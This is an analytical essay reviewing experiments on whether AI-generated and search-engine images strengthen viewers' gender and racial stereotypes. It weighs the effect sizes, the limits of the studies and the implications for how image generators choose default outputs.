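*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 423 Americans from a nationally representative sample. Participants in one group each used Google to find and upload pictures of 22 occupations, and those in another did the same with text from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants also rated the occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

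The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 stronger, ignoring direction, than those of either other group. The text group's ratings were almost the same as the control group's. The difference was much larger than average for some occupations. For example, the text group rated "model" at −0.32, while the picture group rated it at −0.62.

Smith and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that pictures alter beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world, but only Kay and colleagues measured such beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues asked about associations, and a stronger association isn't always a mistake. For example, someone who comes to link nursing more closely with women may have moved towards the official figures.

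The comparison with text is still useful because it resembles the case where a page would have had no picture without a generator.

Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who sorts faster when "men" and "science" share a key than when "women" and "science" do gets a positive score. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. It also scored 0.05 higher than the text group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group.

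Psychologists disagree about how reliable this test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results only suggestive. They are more confident in the ratings, partly because an earlier experiment with nearly the same design but no control group gave a similar result.

### Six generated faces

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, compared pictures from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, with more varied pictures from versions they had fine-tuned. In each of four experiments, participants looked at six faces, answered questions about each one, such as the person's age and skin tone, and then estimated a percentage. Another 135 people per question gave an estimate without seeing any faces.

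| Percentage to estimate | Stereotyped set | Inclusive set | Effect of stereotyped set | Effect of inclusive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people among American chefs, dietitians or journalists | All white | One face from each of six racial groups | No significant change | Lower |
| Men among American accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Three men, three women | Higher | Lower |
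| Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All covered | Three covered, three not | Higher | Lower |

The exception in the first row is important, because Bianchi and colleagues' best-known result was also about race in occupations.

The researchers describe lower estimates as less biased, but a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. The inclusive set for chefs was one-sixth white, far below the white share of the American workforce. Participants also had to record each face's race or gender just before answering a question about it, so some may have treated the faces as a hint. People who scroll past a picture on a website aren't prompted this way.

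### Financial managers seen for 1.5 seconds

The experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) more closely resembled scrolling through images. Participants repeatedly saw six photographs of real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, they saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, three at a time, for 1.5 seconds. White men made up 85% of those images.

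The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points (95% interval: one to 13), or 0.46 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

Participants saw each image only briefly, but they saw many in one sitting, all about the same job, and then answered the same question they had just been answering. In ordinary life, few people see dozens of financial managers in a row.

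### Stereotyped pictures that changed nothing

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports the most important negative result. Across three studies, 1,881 people tried out what they thought was a prototype generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four SDXL pictures for each, including pictures of workers in 12 gender-stereotyped jobs. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. Participants then took an implicit test, on which a higher score meant that they linked brilliance more strongly with men than with women.

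| Pictures of workers | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| None, only objects such as books | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four fit | 0.15 | – | – |
| Half women, half men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't raise the score or change what people openly said about gender and brilliance. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants already held the stereotype, so a few more examples added little. That is plausible, but the test also didn't directly measure beliefs about what the pictures showed. Someone could come away thinking that nearly all engineers are men without changing their mind about who is brilliant.

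The study was too small to rule out a slight effect. For the fully stereotyped pictures, the results are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.16 standard deviations.

In Study 1, pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the objects. In Study 2 the drop was 0.13 and could have been chance, though the comparison with people who saw no pictures just reached statistical significance. In Study 3 the score was slightly higher than after the objects. Weighted by sample size, the three comparisons with the objects average a reduction of 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.23. There may be a small effect, but the evidence for it is weak.

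The researchers ran Study 3 in February 2025, soon after the American presidential inauguration, and wonder whether people were tired of news about diversity and AI. They didn't test this, and chance variation between studies could also explain the failure.

### Whether labels help

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki told some participants that AI had made the faces and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference for either the stereotyped or the inclusive faces. If each group had about 135 people, the comparison would probably have detected an effect of a third of a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one.

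In a different task, an "AI" label made people easier to influence. Glickman and Sharot asked participants whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then showed them answers from an AI that leaned towards "sad". Participants gradually picked up the same bias, but less strongly if the researchers told them the answers came from a person. The AI in that task was offering a judgement, and people may have thought it was good at the task, whereas a picture labelled "made by AI" doesn't come with a judgement.

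A label saying where a picture came from is also different from a warning that it may be stereotyped. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) examines how awareness of stereotypes affects which generated pictures people choose. According to JoVE's machine-generated summary of the paper, awareness led people to correct their choices when they thought a stereotype was harmful, but not when they thought it was harmless. Most people would probably see a white male software developer on a worksheet as harmless, so a warning might not change a teacher's choice of that picture.

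### From beliefs to behaviour

The firmest evidence is for changes in viewers' estimates, which Kay and colleagues and AlDahoul's team both found, although stereotyped faces didn't change every estimate. The evidence on implicit associations is mixed. Guilbeault and colleagues found that they increased after image searches, but Sim and colleagues found no increase after people viewed generated pictures. A change in estimates or implicit associations doesn't show that people will treat anyone differently.

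The closest evidence on discrimination comes from image search. Sim and colleagues cite work by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in which people who had seen stereotyped results for an occupation favoured men more in simulated hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotyped results. Sim and colleagues also cite this work as finding that stereotyped results didn't change people's thinking, so the less stereotyped results may have caused much of the gap. No experiment described here shows that generated pictures change whom employers hire or which jobs people apply for.

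The evidence is better for one kind of behaviour, choosing pictures. In Gao and colleagues' five experiments, with 2,994 American adults, people were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when the options included more of them. Kay and colleagues found that people also prefer pictures that match the majority gender in a job. For a job where 90% of workers are men, they estimated that a picture of a man had roughly double the odds of being chosen, even after allowing for differences such as how professional the person looks.

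This preference can make published pictures more skewed than generated ones. Suppose that 25% of a generator's engineers are women and that users are twice as likely to pick any given man. The share of women among the pictures they pick is then

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 2 \times 0.75} \approx 14\%$$

Even if the generator produced equal numbers of women and men, only a third of the chosen engineers would be women. Audits count the images a generator produces, so they may understate the skew in the images the public sees.

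### From one session to years of pictures

Researchers often use cultivation theory to apply the results of short experiments to everyday life. The theory holds that long exposure to television gradually shapes what viewers believe about the world. It may well apply to generated pictures, but none of these experiments tests it.

Whether small effects build up depends mainly on how fast they fade. Suppose each viewing moves a belief a fraction $k$ of the way towards what the pictures show, and a fraction $d$ of the accumulated shift wears off before the next viewing. Measured just after a viewing, the shift eventually settles at

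$$x = \frac{k}{1-(1-k)(1-d)}$$

of the full distance. Take $k$ as 0.07, in line with Kay and colleagues' result. If everything wears off between viewings, the shift never exceeds 7%. If half wears off, it settles at 13%, and if only a tenth does, at 43%. With no fading at all, the viewer would end up believing exactly what the pictures show. So the same laboratory result is compatible with a trivial effect and a very large one, and three days of follow-up on an implicit test isn't enough to choose between them.

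This model probably overstates how much images influence people. It assumes that the hundredth picture has as much influence as the first, and that viewers learn nothing from colleagues, relatives or their own doctor. In Kay and colleagues' study, participants' first estimates tracked the official figures quite closely, explaining about 72% of the variation. The participants were adults who had seen decades of films, adverts and stock photographs, so either those pictures were fairly accurate on average or people had corrected for them.

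Glickman and Sharot point out that children may be easier to influence, but all of these experiments used adults. Sim and colleagues found that people who used generators more often also held more sexist views. The pictures might have influenced their views, but people with such views could also be more likely to use generators.

A small effect can matter when the audience is large. Suppose one person in ten holds a stereotype strongly enough to act on it, for example by passing over a woman for a job. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would raise that share to about 10.9%, or 9,000 more people in every million viewers. A simple experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect such a shift reliably, while Sim and colleagues had about 170.

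The estimate of 9,000 extra people holds only if the shift lasts until they make a decision. If it fades within an hour, it affects only those who decide soon after seeing the pictures. Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could have substantial consequences because people see AI output so often. That seems right for frequent decisions, but it is less convincing for a manager who hires twice a year.

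### What a host should draw by default

Several of these results suggest that pictures that contradict a stereotype can change people's views at least as easily as pictures that confirm it. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki's inclusive faces lowered estimates on all four questions, while their stereotyped faces raised them on three. Images not made by AI can also have this effect. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 1,800 Americans using magazine covers and film posters, and report that diverse ones reduced bias while uniform ones may reinforce it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes experiments with AI-written text that could either strengthen or reverse participants' gender stereotypes.

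Stereotyped images may have little effect on people who already hold the stereotype, because only images that contradict it show them something new. Much of the harm from a skewed generator could then come from not showing people images that would weaken their stereotypes. A company choosing a default should therefore compare the effects of stereotyped and varied images directly, rather than comparing each with showing no images. A stereotyped default with no measurable effect by itself can still leave viewers more biased than a varied one would.

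This is a decent argument for variety, but a poor one for always drawing the opposite of the stereotype. The benefit to implicit associations failed to replicate, and almost nobody wants such a default. When Sim and colleagues made participants choose a policy, 44% wanted pictures to match the real workforce and 32% wanted equal numbers of women and men. Only 4% wanted pictures that go against the stereotype to reduce inequality. (Exaggerated stereotypes, which many generators actually produce, got 1.3%.)

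Choosing between images that match the workforce and images split equally between women and men is harder. An equal split had no effect on implicit scores in either of Sim and colleagues' tests, but AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki found that it lowered estimates of men's share. Where a job is mostly male, lower estimates could make viewers less accurate, but the error would be small. By Kay and colleagues' formula, showing 50% women for a job that is 20% female would raise the average estimate of women's share by about two percentage points.

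Participants in Kay and colleagues' study rated search results as better when they matched the stereotype, so a company that looks only at satisfaction scores could unintentionally adopt a skewed default. Kay and colleagues don't recommend any particular design. Munson, a co-author, took a similar position in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), saying of search engine designers, "I would feel better if people are at least aware of the consequences".

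A company that hosts a generator could measure those consequences better than any laboratory. It could give randomly chosen users a more varied default for several months, then survey them weeks later about who does which jobs. It could easily reach 6,300 people per group, but it would need their consent, and the study would not cover people who see the images elsewhere.
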